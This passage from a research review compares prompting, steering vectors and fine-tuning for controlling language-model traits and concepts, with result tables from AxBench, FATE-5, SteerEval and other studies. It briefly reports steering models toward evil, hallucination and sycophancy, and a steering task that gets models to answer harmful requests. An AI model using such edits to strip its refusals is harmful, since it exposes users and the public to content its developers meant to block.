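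### Effects on general ability

The next table gives accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K, averaged over the three edits that strengthen a trait.

| | Llama, MMLU | Llama, GSM8K | Qwen, MMLU | Qwen, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 68.3% | 77.1% | 71.8% | 78.5% |
| Steering | 67.3% | 74.8% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| TFTV | 68.2% | 74.8% | 71.4% | 77.0% |
| Task vector | 65.6% | 70.8% | 71.6% | 77.3% |
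| CWS | 66.3% | 62.7% | 71.6% | 68.1% |

Perin and colleagues claim that their edit preserves ability better than the fine-tuned methods, noting its higher MMLU score in five of six cases. This is fair for Llama, but on Qwen the edit and the task vector are nearly level. On GSM8K the task vector did better in four of six cases. Its lower Llama average comes from the evil model, which fell to 59.97%. CWS had the largest losses, including a fall to 36.09% for hallucination on Llama. Its high trait scores therefore came with a loss of ability that the coherence limit did not catch.

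### Suppressing a trait

To test suppression, Perin and colleagues told the models to show each trait and applied the same edits with the sign reversed. Lower scores are better here:

| | Prompted | Steering | TFTV | Task vector | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 95.42 | 58.67 | 0.49 | 8.59 | 1.64 |
| Llama, hallucination | 97.53 | 79.13 | 1.85 | 26.02 | 3.26 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 92.06 | 53.65 | 14.62 | 32.29 | 24.91 |
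| Qwen, evil | 69.85 | 12.77 | 0.17 | 24.46 | 0.00 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 79.94 | 38.61 | 0.14 | 33.66 | 0.00 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 64.72 | 10.88 | 3.14 | 10.48 | 5.79 |

The training-free edit beat the task vector in all six cases and CWS in four. MMLU accuracy stayed within about two points of the unmodified model's. On GSM8K, the edit did better than the task vector for every Llama trait and worse for every Qwen trait. Llama's GSM8K accuracy fell to 0.30% when CWS was used to suppress hallucination.

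These results are weaker evidence about fine-tuning than the earlier ones. The experiment trained a model to be evil, for example, and used the resulting change as the task vector to subtract. A developer who wanted a model to resist such prompts would more naturally fine-tune it on good answers to them, but the study did not include a model trained that way.

The training-free edits also combined well. Subtracting all three from Llama reduced evil to 0.03, hallucination to 1.54 and sycophancy to 1.94, with GSM8K accuracy at 79.15%. The three task vectors together left hallucination at 44.71 and reduced GSM8K accuracy to 32.90%. However, the combined edit's coherence score fell to 61.14 on the sycophancy questions, below the minimum Perin and colleagues had used to choose their settings.

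They also tested humour and optimism, two traits closer to everyday manner, but did not compare the results with a fine-tuned model. The humour score rose from 0.05 to 79.16 on Llama and from 0 to 88.39 on Qwen, with almost no change in MMLU or GSM8K scores. The optimism score started above 80 on both models and rose to 96.89 on Llama and 99.27 on Qwen.

The effects were usually smaller on other researchers' tests. The sycophancy edit raised Llama's agreement with users' opinions on language technology from 95.25% to 97.88%, but slightly lowered its agreement on politics. The hallucination edit reduced Qwen's TruthfulQA accuracy from 47.98% to 28.27%, but Llama's only from 37.58% to 35.01%. A trait score near 100 on 20 questions therefore doesn't guarantee a large change on other tests. Without results from fine-tuned models on these tests, we can't tell whether the effects of training would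 have carried over better.

### Examples, LoRA and steering on the Big Five

An earlier study, *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation* (Handa, Wu and colleagues, 2025), found steering much weaker than training on the Big Five. It compared three ways of raising each trait in small models. The first was a prompt that gave example answers for all five traits and then told the model to adopt one trait. The second was a rank-64 LoRA adapter for each trait, trained for two epochs on answers that showed the trait strongly. The third was a steering vector made from answers at both ends of the trait, with a search for the best layer and strength. Steering was tested only on Gemma-2-2B.

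A classifier judged which trait each answer showed. The table gives the increase over each method's own baseline, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Gemma, examples | Gemma, steering | Gemma, LoRA | Llama-3-8B, examples | Llama-3-8B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Agreeableness | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.97 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| Neuroticism | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
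| Openness | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Average | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Steering did worse than both alternatives on every trait. Its average gain was 53% of LoRA's, which is roughly the share of the gap it closed, although the baselines differed between methods. The abstract calls steering's effectiveness "competitive", which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

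The prompt with examples came much closer to LoRA, with 93% of its average gain on Gemma and 87% on Llama. It beat LoRA in six of the ten comparisons, and without agreeableness its average gain was higher than LoRA's on both models. Openness hardly changed under any method. Handa and colleagues attribute this to the models being open by default, which would leave little to gain.

Steering at these settings also damaged the model. MMLU accuracy fell by 45 percentage points with the agreeableness vector and by 43 with the conscientiousness vector. LoRA's largest loss on Gemma was 15 points, and the prompt's was 8. Handa and colleagues ran each test only once, with 50 questions from each of seven subjects, but losses of over 40 points are too large to be noise. The vectors did this much damage while producing only a moderate amount of the trait, so they were probably poor vectors or used at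 a bad setting. Feng and colleagues got much better results with vectors on larger models.

The classifier may have helped LoRA, because it came from the same earlier project as the training answers and may have favoured their style. The example prompts also used those answers, but could include only a few of them.

### Asking for a chosen level of a trait

All these studies give the best score to the method that produces the most or the least of a trait. In FATE-5, Cho and colleagues instead asked for a particular level between 0 and 100, so too much of a trait counts as an error.

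Write b for the requested level and s(b) for the level the model shows. The error is then

RMSE = √E[(s(b) − b)²]

If developers request every level from 0 to 100 equally often, a model that always scores 100 has a root-mean-square error of 100/√3, or 57.7 points. A model that ignores the request and always scores 50 has an error of 100/√12, or 28.9 points, which is half as large. Using the maximum-scoring model as the upper bound would therefore reward methods for moving away from the target.

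The proper limit for this task is zero error, which no method can beat and which can be defined without a fine-tuned model. A real questionnaire can't quite measure zero error because its scores can take only certain values. One of the two that Cho and colleagues used, for example, has only ten items, two per trait.

Cho and colleagues' own method is a trained one. A small network converts the five requested levels into 64 vectors, which go in front of the prompt as if they were words. The network learns from about 46,000 dialogue examples and from questionnaire answers calculated to match the requested levels. A LoRA adapter trained with DPO then makes the dialogue more natural. They compared this with a prompt that states the levels as numbers, with steering, and with their own versions of two other trained methods. PsychAdapter learns to add vectors at the middle layers, and DPG learns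 to generate LoRA-style weight changes. The table gives the error on questionnaires that none of the methods had trained on:

| | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | OLMo-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50 | 28.9 | 28.9 | 28.9 |
| Prompting | 20.7 | 18.0 | 25.4 |
| Steering | 28.8 | 28.6 | 26.8 |
| PsychAdapter | 28.8 | 39.8 | 27.3 |
| DPG | 28.5 | 30.8 | 28.7 |
| FATE-5 | 10.5 | 8.9 | 12.4 |

Prompting closed 45% of the gap between the "always 50" baseline and FATE-5 on Llama, just over half on Gemma and 21% on OLMo. Steering closed almost none of it on Llama and Gemma, and 13% on OLMo. But prompting beat the other two trained methods on all three models, so training was not enough by itself to hit a requested level.

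A separate test measured whether the shown level rises with the requested one. On Llama, with conversationally phrased questions, the correlation was 0.99 for FATE-5, 0.93 for prompting, 0.74 for DPG, 0.67 for PsychAdapter and 0.45 for steering. A model can have a high correlation and still make large errors. For example, a model that shows 45, 50 and 55 when asked for 20, 50 and 80 has a perfect correlation but misses two of the three targets by 25 points.

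Steering might do better with calibration. Cho and colleagues mapped requested levels linearly to steering coefficients, from the most negative at 0 to the most positive at 100. They chose the overall strength by how well the steered model predicted example dialogue. A developer could instead measure the trait score at several coefficients and pick the one that gives the requested level. This would require no training, but it couldn't fix a vector that also makes the text unnatural.

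Steering was about level with FATE-5 on the easier question of which of two speakers shows more of a trait. LLM judges picked the right speaker in 77.3% of steered dialogues and 75.3% of FATE-5 dialogues on Llama, 74.3% and 76.3% on Gemma, and 80.3% and 72.7% on OLMo. With 100 dialogues per method, the differences on Llama and Gemma are within the noise. The same judges rated the steered dialogues between 2.6 and 21.6 out of 100 for naturalness, compared with 39.1 to 45.4 for FATE-5.

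Much of FATE-5's success seems to come from the questionnaire answers in its training data, which PsychAdapter and DPG did not have. When Cho and colleagues trained the network on dialogue alone and then applied DPO, judges picked the right speaker only 51.3% of the time, hardly better than chance. A prompt that stated the numbers reached 69.0% in the same set of tests.

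## Why can prompting beat fine-tuning?

In the trait studies, good prompts often came close to fine-tuning and sometimes beat it. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer advantage for prompting. It compared a dozen ways of making a model bring a given concept into its answers, and on average prompting came first and fine-tuning second. Training-free steering vectors were far behind both, although they had nearly tied with SFT in Feng and colleagues' results.

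### What AxBench measures

The benchmark, usually written AxBench, has four sets of 500 concepts, two for Gemma-2-2B and two for Gemma-2-9B, which are Google models with about 2 and 9 billion parameters. The concepts come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands. Researchers call each direction a feature, and an automatic process had already labelled these features with the kind of text that activates them. Typical labels describe words about a certain subject, or code with syntax errors. Most of the concepts are therefore topics or surface patterns, and few are traits like those PersonalityBench tests.

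The model has to answer an ordinary request while working in the concept. It might have to explain how to sort a list, for example, and mention the Golden Gate Bridge. An LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 for each of three things: the presence of the concept (c), how well the answer follows the instruction (i), and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

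The score is the harmonic mean of three ratings, so it is 0 if any rating is 0. A fluent, helpful explanation of sorting that never mentions the bridge gets ratings of 0, 2 and 2 and scores 0, though its ordinary average would be 1.33. An answer that praises the bridge but ignores the question also scores 0. If the bridge appears but feels forced, the ratings might be 1, 2 and 2, for a score of 3/(1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. A method that handles half of its answers perfectly and leaves the concept out of the rest averages 1.0.

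Wu, Arora and colleagues tried steering vectors at 14 strengths per concept, chose the best strength using five requests and scored it on five others. They made no such adjustment for prompts or fine-tuned models, so this part of the procedure favoured steering.

### The results

| | Prompt | LoReFT | SFT, all weights | LoRA | ReFT-r1 | Difference in means | SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
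| 2B, first set | 0.698 | 0.701 | 0.637 | 0.637 | 0.633 | 0.297 | 0.177 |
| 2B, second set | 0.731 | 0.722 | 0.714 | 0.641 | 0.509 | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| 9B, first set | 1.075 | 0.777 | – | 0.602 | 0.630 | 0.322 | 0.191 |
| 9B, second set | 1.072 | 0.764 | – | 0.580 | 0.401 | 0.158 | 0.140 |
| Average | 0.894 | 0.741 | – | 0.615 | 0.543 | 0.239 | 0.165 |

LoReFT is a light form of fine-tuning that trains small changes to the activations instead of the weights. Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which uses gradient descent to learn a single vector for both detecting a concept and steering the model to produce it. Difference in means is the usual training-free way to make a steering vector, by subtracting one set of average activations from another.

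Full SFT takes more computation, so Wu, Arora and colleagues ran it only on the 2B model and the first 20 concepts. The fair comparison is with prompting on the same model, where SFT scored 0.061 lower on one set and 0.017 lower on the other. With so few concepts, gaps of this size could be due to chance.

Prompting's lead comes almost entirely from the 9B model, where it averages 1.07 and LoReFT averages 0.77. On the 2B model, both average about 0.71. If the table had labelled fine-tuning the "upper bound", prompting would have far exceeded it on the 9B model. The table has no scores for an unmodified model, so readers can't use it to calculate the share of the gap closed.

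### Why the prompt did better

The prompted and fine-tuned models receive different information. For each concept, another language model writes a prompt that tells Gemma to bring, say, baseball into every answer. A fine-tuned model gets no such description and has to learn the concept from 72 GPT-4o-mini answers that contain it. If the concept is apple trees, it might learn to mention fruit or gardening instead. Wu, Arora and colleagues used few training examples to keep the trained methods practical. But each example cost less than a hundredth of a cent, so a developer who cared about one concept could afford many more, which might change the ranking.

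Prompting also relies on earlier training, although the person writing the prompt does none. Google had already trained both Gemma models to follow instructions. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) points out that this can make prompting seem an unfair baseline. In effect, AxBench compares training on 72 new examples with the much larger amount of instruction training behind a prompt. The benefit of that earlier training seems fairly specific to written instructions. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) tracked two model families through training and found that the instruction-tuned versions copied a bare series of examples less closely than the base models.

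If prompts work through this skill, their scores should rise as models get better at following instructions, and they do. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, extended the comparison to the newer Gemma-3 models. Prompting scored 1.486 on the 12B model and 1.547 on the 27B model. The best trained method, a learned steering vector, scored 1.230 and 1.269, and LoRA stayed below 1. These tests used fewer concepts and allowed longer answers, so the figures are not comparable with those for Gemma-2, but the gaps between methods on the same model are informative. (The same skill has a drawback, since a user's instruction can more easily cancel a prompt in a larger model.)

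Weak training settings explain some of the gap too. Wu, Yu and colleagues searched more widely for good settings and varied the strength of the change during training. They also designed an objective called RePS, which makes an answer with the concept more likely relative to one without it. On the second 2B set, LoRA rose from 0.641 to 0.723 with the ordinary SFT loss and to 0.793 with RePS. LoReFT reached 0.790 with SFT and 0.805 with RePS. Three of these four scores are above the prompt's 0.731.

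Prompting still led on the 9B model, scoring 1.075 against 0.892 for the best of the retuned methods. LoRA still scored about 0.6, lower than on the 2B model. A larger model is unlikely to be harder to fine-tune for the same kind of task, so this LoRA baseline may still have been badly tuned. Wu, Yu and colleagues say that a more exhaustive search might improve the results for LoRA and LoReFT.

Gröger and colleagues obtained a much higher LoRA score by testing four learning rates and choosing among them by the judge's score. LoRA averaged 0.914 over all 500 concepts in a set for the 2B model. They used shorter answers and different requests than AxBench, and did not test prompting under the same conditions. However, their difference-in-means vector scored 0.180 at the layer AxBench used, close to AxBench's 0.178, so the two scales seem similar. A well-tuned LoRA adapter would therefore probably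 beat prompting on the 2B model. They did not repeat the experiment on the 9B model, where prompting had a large lead.

### Why training-free vectors did so badly

Difference in means averaged 0.239 on AxBench, about a quarter of prompting's score. The benchmark is good evidence for prompting, but it does not support the idea that low-compute methods in general can replace fine-tuning.

The trouble seems to lie in how researchers find the vector, as in Xu and colleagues' comparison of learned and extracted vectors. Gröger and colleagues trained a constant vector for each layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared it with vectors extracted without training:

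| | Overall | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Concepts with a score above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.914 | 0.98 | 1.58 | 1.14 | 446 of 500 |
| Learned vectors | 0.867 | 0.97 | 1.49 | 1.12 | 435 of 500 |
| Difference in means, every layer | 0.207 | 0.26 | 1.73 | 0.79 | 132 of 500 |

The learned vectors came within about 5% of LoRA. The extracted vectors kept answers relevant but usually failed to introduce the concept. Doubling the coefficient cut the overall score to 0.017 because the text became incoherent.

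The same researchers also tested four traits closer to style, on 18 models. They scored answers by their overlap with reference answers, on a scale where the unmodified model scores 0. For answering in bullet points, the best extracted vector scored 0.88 and the learned one 0.89. The corresponding scores were −0.05 and 0.29 for talking like a pirate, −0.06 and 0.19 for a grumpy critic, and 0.01 and 0.43 for answering in French. A good pirate answer gets little credit if its wording differs from the reference, so all the scores may be too low, but this affects the learned vectors too.

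These results seem hard to square with the good scores that Feng and colleagues and others got from extracted vectors. One possible explanation is how specific the target is. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, built a benchmark called SteerEval that asks for the same quality at three levels of detail. A broad target might be to sound autonomous instead of dependent. The middle level adds a way of doing so, such as stressing one's own choices. The narrow level demands an exact marker, such as the word "self-authored". The table gives harmonic means for the personality targets, here on a scale from 0 to 4, averaged over Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B:

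| | Broad | Middle | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| Prompt | 2.74 | 3.02 | 3.28 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.17 | 3.43 | 3.49 |
| Difference in means | 2.82 | 3.05 | 0.07 |
| Learned vector (RePS) | 2.90 | 3.31 | 1.23 |

The extracted vector did slightly better than a plain prompt on broad personality targets, but no better than the unmodified model on narrow ones. A prompt can contain a specific word, but it isn't obvious how a vector that makes independent-sounding text more likely could single one out. Xu, Xu and colleagues suggest that this helps explain AxBench, where many concepts are narrow. It would also explain why extracted vectors do well on the Big Five, which are very broad traits. SteerEval has only eight concepts per level in each domain, and because it includes no fine-tuned model, it can't show whether fine-tuning would also have beaten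 the prompts on personality.

Jørgensen and Hansen offer a different defence of training-free steering, for SAE features. Training an SAE takes gradients, but it happens only once, on general text, and steering with the SAE's features needs no further training. They argue that features did badly on AxBench partly because the automatic labels were poor. They relabelled features of Gemma-2-9B using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag posts with topics such as baseball. When a feature was active mainly on posts with one tag, they labelled it with that tag. They then steered by holding the feature at a fixed high value while the model answered.

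On several forums, the features scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, though still below prompting. This is a large improvement on 0.191, the higher of the two SAE scores for the 9B model. However, the LoRA score comes from the original concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags on each forum. Prompting scored higher on these simpler topics than on the original labels, and LoRA might have too. Their method is useful for finding features that steer well, but a developer who already has a concept in mind may not find a matching feature.

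They also found that the judge gave a concept rating of 0 to some answers that clearly contained the topic. Because the overall score is a harmonic mean, each such error reduces the answer's score to 0.

### Learned steering that matches prompting

Since 2025, three learned methods have matched or outperformed prompting on AxBench. All of them use gradient descent, so they belong with fine-tuning in any comparison of training with training-free control.

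The first was HyperSteer, from June 2025. In *HYPERSTEER*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained a second network, adapted from a copy of Gemma, to produce steering vectors from a written description of the concept and the activations that the user's request produces in the main model. Ordinary fine-tuning on AxBench lacks this description. After training on about 16,000 concepts, HyperSteer scored slightly higher than prompting on new requests involving concepts from its training data, but lower on new concepts. Without access to the request, the network produced the same vector for a concept every time, and its score on familiar concepts fell from 0.742 to 0.512 on the 2B model.

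In *Steer Like the LLM* (May 2026), Geert Heyman and Frederik Vandeputte looked at what a prompt does to the activations. They ran the same response through a model with the prompt and without it, then subtracted one set of activations from the other. With a prompt for sycophancy, the difference was large on some tokens and close to zero on others. An ordinary steering vector pushes equally on every token, so they let the strength depend on the current activation:

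h ← h + α · λ(h) · v, where λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

The vector v and the values w and b come from training. If w·h + b is 1.5 on one token and −0.4 on the next, the first token receives 1.5αv and the second receives nothing.

They trained this formula in two ways. One was the usual SFT approach of making the example responses more likely. The other made the steered activations match those of the prompted model as closely as possible. They also tried both approaches with a constant strength. The table gives AxBench scores for versions that steer at every layer:

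| Training target | Strength | 2B | 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example responses | Constant | 0.792 | 0.757 |
| Example responses | Varies by token | 0.690 | 0.827 |
| Prompted activations | Constant | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Prompted activations | Varies by token | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompt, for comparison | – | 0.731 | 1.075 |

On the 9B model, imitating the prompted activations added about 0.3 to the score, while varying the strength added only about 0.07. This suggests that the training signal was a large part of the problem for methods trained on the example responses. The prompted activations supply thousands of numbers to match at every token and layer, and they reflect how the model itself carries out the instruction. The pattern is less clear on the 2B model, because neither change helped without the other.

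The best version beat the prompt it imitated by expressing the concept more strongly. On the 2B model, this made the answers noticeably less relevant to the request.

The method also worked on three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted the steering strength until the answers were as coherent as the prompted ones, then compared trait scores out of 100:

| | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
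|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Imitation of the prompt, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |

The imitation matched the prompt on both Llama models and clearly beat it on Qwen. The training-free vector did poorly even though these traits are broad, so the target's breadth can't be the only factor. The vector did better when the researchers allowed less coherent text, reaching 74.8 on Qwen at a coherence score of 80.

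Steering imitated the prompt less successfully when the instructions were about exact formatting. On Gemma-2-9B, the prompt produced the right format 85.7% of the time and the best steering method 71.9%. Some instructions included a detail such as the number of sections, which a single vector for "use sections" cannot convey.

The third method, FLAS, also dates from May 2026. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, trained a small network to move the activations in three steps, with each step depending on the description of the concept and the result of the previous step. Like HyperSteer, it trained on about 16,000 concepts and can handle a new one from its description alone. The next table compares the three methods on the AxBench sets for layer 20:

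| | 2B, familiar concepts | 2B, new concepts | 9B, familiar concepts | 9B, new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| *Steer Like the LLM* | 0.871 | – | 1.120 | – |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |

FLAS has the highest score in every column. Its lead over prompting on new concepts is large on the 2B model but only 0.022 on the 9B model. That is less than the margin of error of about 0.05 that Jin and colleagues give for their 2B score, so FLAS and prompting probably handle new concepts about equally well on the 9B model.

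## How strong are the fine-tuned baselines?

The AxBench results suggest that fine-tuning scores depend heavily on how researchers run the training, so a training-free method that "matches fine-tuning" may only have matched a weak version of it. For example, the SFT scores in the three PersonalityBench papers all seem to come from one LoRA set-up with a single rank and learning-rate schedule.

### Ten examples or a hundred?

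*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with fine-tuning when example responses are scarce. Some of its 11 tasks concern manner, such as answering in overly complex vocabulary or rewriting a negative film review as a positive one. Others concern skill or format, such as step-by-step arithmetic and C++ code. The two fine-tuned baselines, a rank-1 LoRA adapter and ReFT, a close relative of LoReFT, were trained on ten examples per task.

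Steering came in two forms. The simpler one adds a vector at every layer with the same coefficient throughout. The other, called CLAS, lets the coefficient depend on the current activation, much as in *Steer Like the LLM*. Gradient descent learns that dependence, so CLAS is a trained method, and only fixed-strength steering counts as training-free. The table gives average accuracy over the 11 tasks for Qwen2.5 and three sizes of Llama 3:

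| Examples | Method | Qwen 7B | Llama 70B | Llama 8B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Fixed-strength steering | 65.1% | 74.4% | 73.8% | 51.3% |
| 10 | CLAS | 86.5% | 88.0% | 83.6% | 58.9% |
| 10 | LoRA | 71.7% | 71.0% | 75.5% | 56.8% |
| 10 | ReFT | 69.8% | 77.2% | 67.0% | 59.2% |
| 100 | CLAS | 88.6% | 90.8% | 82.7% | 68.5% |
| 100 | LoRA | 87.7% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 75.5% |
| 100 | ReFT | 87.9% | 79.8% | 87.5% | 74.0% |
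| 450 | CLAS | 89.5% | 90.1% | 86.4% | 69.6% |
| 450 | LoRA | 86.6% | 87.4% | 82.1% | 68.7% |
| 450 | ReFT | 86.0% | 85.9% | 84.3% | 73.5% |

With ten examples, fixed-strength steering beat LoRA only on the 70B model, and that lead depended on one task, getting the model to answer harmful requests. The training examples for this task contained only the beginning of each harmful answer, and LoRA scored at most 2% on it. Without this task, LoRA beat fixed-strength steering by 3 to 15 points on all four models.

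A hundred examples raised LoRA's average by 12 to 19 points. LoRA then overtook CLAS on the two smaller Llama models and came within about a point of it on the other two. Hsu and colleagues did not repeat fixed-strength steering with more examples, because searching for a coefficient becomes slow. But the gain would probably have been small, since the extra examples would only have helped to choose one number. LoRA with 100 examples scored 13 to 24 points higher than fixed-strength steering with ten.

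Steering did much better on the two tasks closest to manner. On complex vocabulary, the average over the four models rose from 7% to 82% with fixed-strength steering and to 37% with LoRA, so steering closed about 250% of the gap between the starting point and LoRA. On film reviews, steering and LoRA were almost level, at 86% and 87%.

The vocabulary task was harder for LoRA than these figures suggest. The prompts told the model to use "childlike, simple vocabulary", and LoRA had to learn to do the opposite from ten examples. The steering vector came from 200 additional prompts, half of which explicitly asked for complex vocabulary. More examples must have helped LoRA here. On the 70B model, it scored 20% for vocabulary and 67% for C++ with ten examples. If neither score had risen with 100 examples, LoRA would have needed almost 100% on the other nine tasks to reach its average of 89.6%.

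LoRA's average fell on all four models when the number of examples rose from 100 to 450. With 50 test questions per task, the drops of one or two points on Qwen and the 70B Llama could be noise, but the drops of five and seven points on the two smaller Llama models are less likely to be. The most likely cause is that the training settings stayed the same regardless of the number of examples. With batches of ten and at most eight passes through the data, LoRA made at most 8 updates with ten examples and 360 with 450, and the same learning rate is unlikely to suit both.

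### Steering a model that is already fine-tuned

If fine-tuning had reached a limit, adding a steering vector to the fine-tuned model should not help. Cui and Chen (2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions in *Painless Activation Steering*. The most distinctive version of their method builds its vector from the model's own mistakes. For each question the model gets wrong, it records the activations with the correct answer attached and with the model's answer attached. The vector is the difference between the averages of these two groups.

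The evaluation covered three versions of the method, three models and 18 tasks. Accuracy improved on the 15 tasks about behaviour. The best version in each group gained an average of 10.1 points on social bias, 5.2 on moral judgement and 34.8 on truthfulness and sycophancy. On the other three tasks, which tested science knowledge and logical reasoning, one model gained 3 to 7 points and the other two barely changed.

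The larger gains came with a drop in MMLU accuracy, which averaged 21 points with the sycophancy vectors and 13 with the truthfulness vectors. The search for the best coefficient went as high as 32 for sycophancy. Limiting the coefficient to 5 reduced the average loss to 9 points.

To compare steering with SFT, Cui and Chen used Vicuna-7B and a public copy that others had fine-tuned on TruthfulQA. The fine-tuned copy scored 9 points higher than the original. Steering the original with their best vector raised its score by about 31 points, which put it 22 points above the fine-tuned copy. (The paper's introduction gives 22 points as the gain over the original, but the detailed results show that it is the lead over the fine-tuned copy.) Steering the fine-tuned copy added 27 points. It then scored 5 points higher than the steered original, a difference within the margin of error.

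On this test, fine-tuning added little or nothing once the model was steered. But the steering benefited from a search over 18 layers and many coefficients, while the fine-tuned model was a single downloaded model that nobody had tuned for this comparison. Cui and Chen say they do not claim an advantage over SFT on other tasks. The result is good evidence that this model was far from an upper bound, but weak evidence about what SFT can do.

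### What ordinary SFT leaves unlearned

More careful training can also get more from the same examples. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025), in *IA2*, started from the observation that a model often does better with a few examples in its prompt than after SFT on those examples. Their method adds a stage before SFT:

1. Put all but one of the training examples in the prompt, ask the remaining question, and record the outputs of the attention layers while the model answers.
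2. Remove the examples from the prompt and train a LoRA adapter to produce the same attention outputs without them.
3. Continue training the same adapter with ordinary SFT on the correct answers.

The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Base with four examples:

| | Examples in the prompt | SFT | Matching, then SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 85.4% | 65.2% | 90.4% |
| Sentiment of financial news | 63.6% | 67.4% | 78.7% |
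| True-or-false reasoning | 66.0% | 52.4% | 62.4% |
| School mathematics | 76.4% | 70.9% | 73.6% |
| Algebra | 60.4% | 50.4% | 55.3% |

Both trained versions used the same examples and the same kind of adapter, and finished with the same SFT loss. They differed only in where SFT started. The adapter could therefore hold better weights than ordinary SFT found, and the examples contained enough information to find them.

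A small set of examples can fit several rules equally well. Suppose a model trains on four film reviews, two positive and two negative, and the positive ones are longer. "Long reviews are positive" then fits the data as well as the real rule does. The SFT loss can approach zero with either rule, so it doesn't favor the right one. Mishra and colleagues suspect that ordinary SFT learns shortcuts of this kind. When the examples are in the prompt, the model interprets them using what it has already learned about reviews, and its activations carry some of that interpretation.

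The adapters' weights support this account. Mishra and colleagues measured how much the weight changes made by two adapters overlap in direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adapters trained in both stages had an average overlap of 0.39 with those trained only to match activations. Adapters trained only with SFT had almost no overlap with either, so longer SFT would probably not have closed the gap in these experiments.

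The SFT baseline was reasonably well tuned, since each method could use the best of three learning rates. But the LoRA adapters changed only the attention matrices, which is often a poor choice. The tests also cover classification and skill rather than the manner of a model's responses. The closest evidence on manner comes from *Steer Like the LLM*, where, on the larger AxBench model, copying a prompted model's activations worked better than training on example responses.

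It is unclear whether more data would remove the advantage over SFT. As the number of examples rose from two to eight, the advantage shrank from 9.4 points to 2.5 on school mathematics but grew from 0.9 to 7.4 on algebra.

### Learning rate, rank and layers

The learning rate is usually the most important setting to get right. A simple case shows why. Suppose that the loss depends on one weight, x, and equals ½λx², where λ measures how sharply the loss curves. With a learning rate η, each training step gives

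x ← (1 − ηλ)x

If the curvature λ is 10, a learning rate of 0.1 reaches the minimum at x = 0 in one step. A rate of 0.01 leaves x at 43% of its starting value after eight steps, and a rate of 0.3 doubles its distance from the minimum with each step. A real model has many weights, and the direction with the sharpest curvature limits how large the rate can be.

Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, found that 46 of 64 papers proposing improvements to LoRA reported results at a fixed learning rate. They then compared ordinary LoRA with nine proposed variants, trying learning rates across three orders of magnitude. On mathematics with Qwen3-0.6B, the best scores of all ten methods were within 0.84 percentage points of each other. Results on other tasks and models were similar, with differences of 1% to 2%. Yet the paper proposing one variant had reported a 40% improvement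 over another. If tuning can remove such large differences between versions of LoRA, a comparison of steering with one untuned LoRA run is hard to trust.

Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and perhaps 15 times in runs of fewer than 100 steps. Its *LoRA Primer* puts the ratio at 20 to 100 and warns that people often keep their full fine-tuning rate by mistake. By either estimate, a LoRA baseline with a copied rate would learn far too slowly. The NPTI study's starting rate of 0.0001 equals the lowest of the three rates that Mishra and colleagues tried, but this only hints that it was too low, because the model and the amount of data were different.

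Rank seems to matter less for manner. A rank-1 LoRA adapter on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, so a rank-8 adapter has about 24 million. Thinking Machines estimates that typical training text contains about one bit of information per token, so even 36,000 answers of 200 tokens each would contain only about 7 million bits. Baseten (2025), a company that sells AI infrastructure, similarly found that on a task of writing clinical notes, ranks 1 and 4 fell behind full fine-tuning only at 30,000 examples, and rank 8 kept up.

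Hsu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from a higher LoRA rank with ten examples. Moving from rank 1 to rank 4 raised the average from 78.8% to 84.2% on Qwen but lowered it from 82.9% to 76.4% on Llama-3.1-8B. The higher ranks also used a lower learning rate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rank.

The choice of layers can matter more. Thinking Machines found that adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on the feed-forward networks, even with about the same number of parameters. Adding attention adapters to the feed-forward ones made no difference. However, these experiments measured loss on text, and a small difference in loss may not produce a visible difference in personality.

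### Who gets the tuning?

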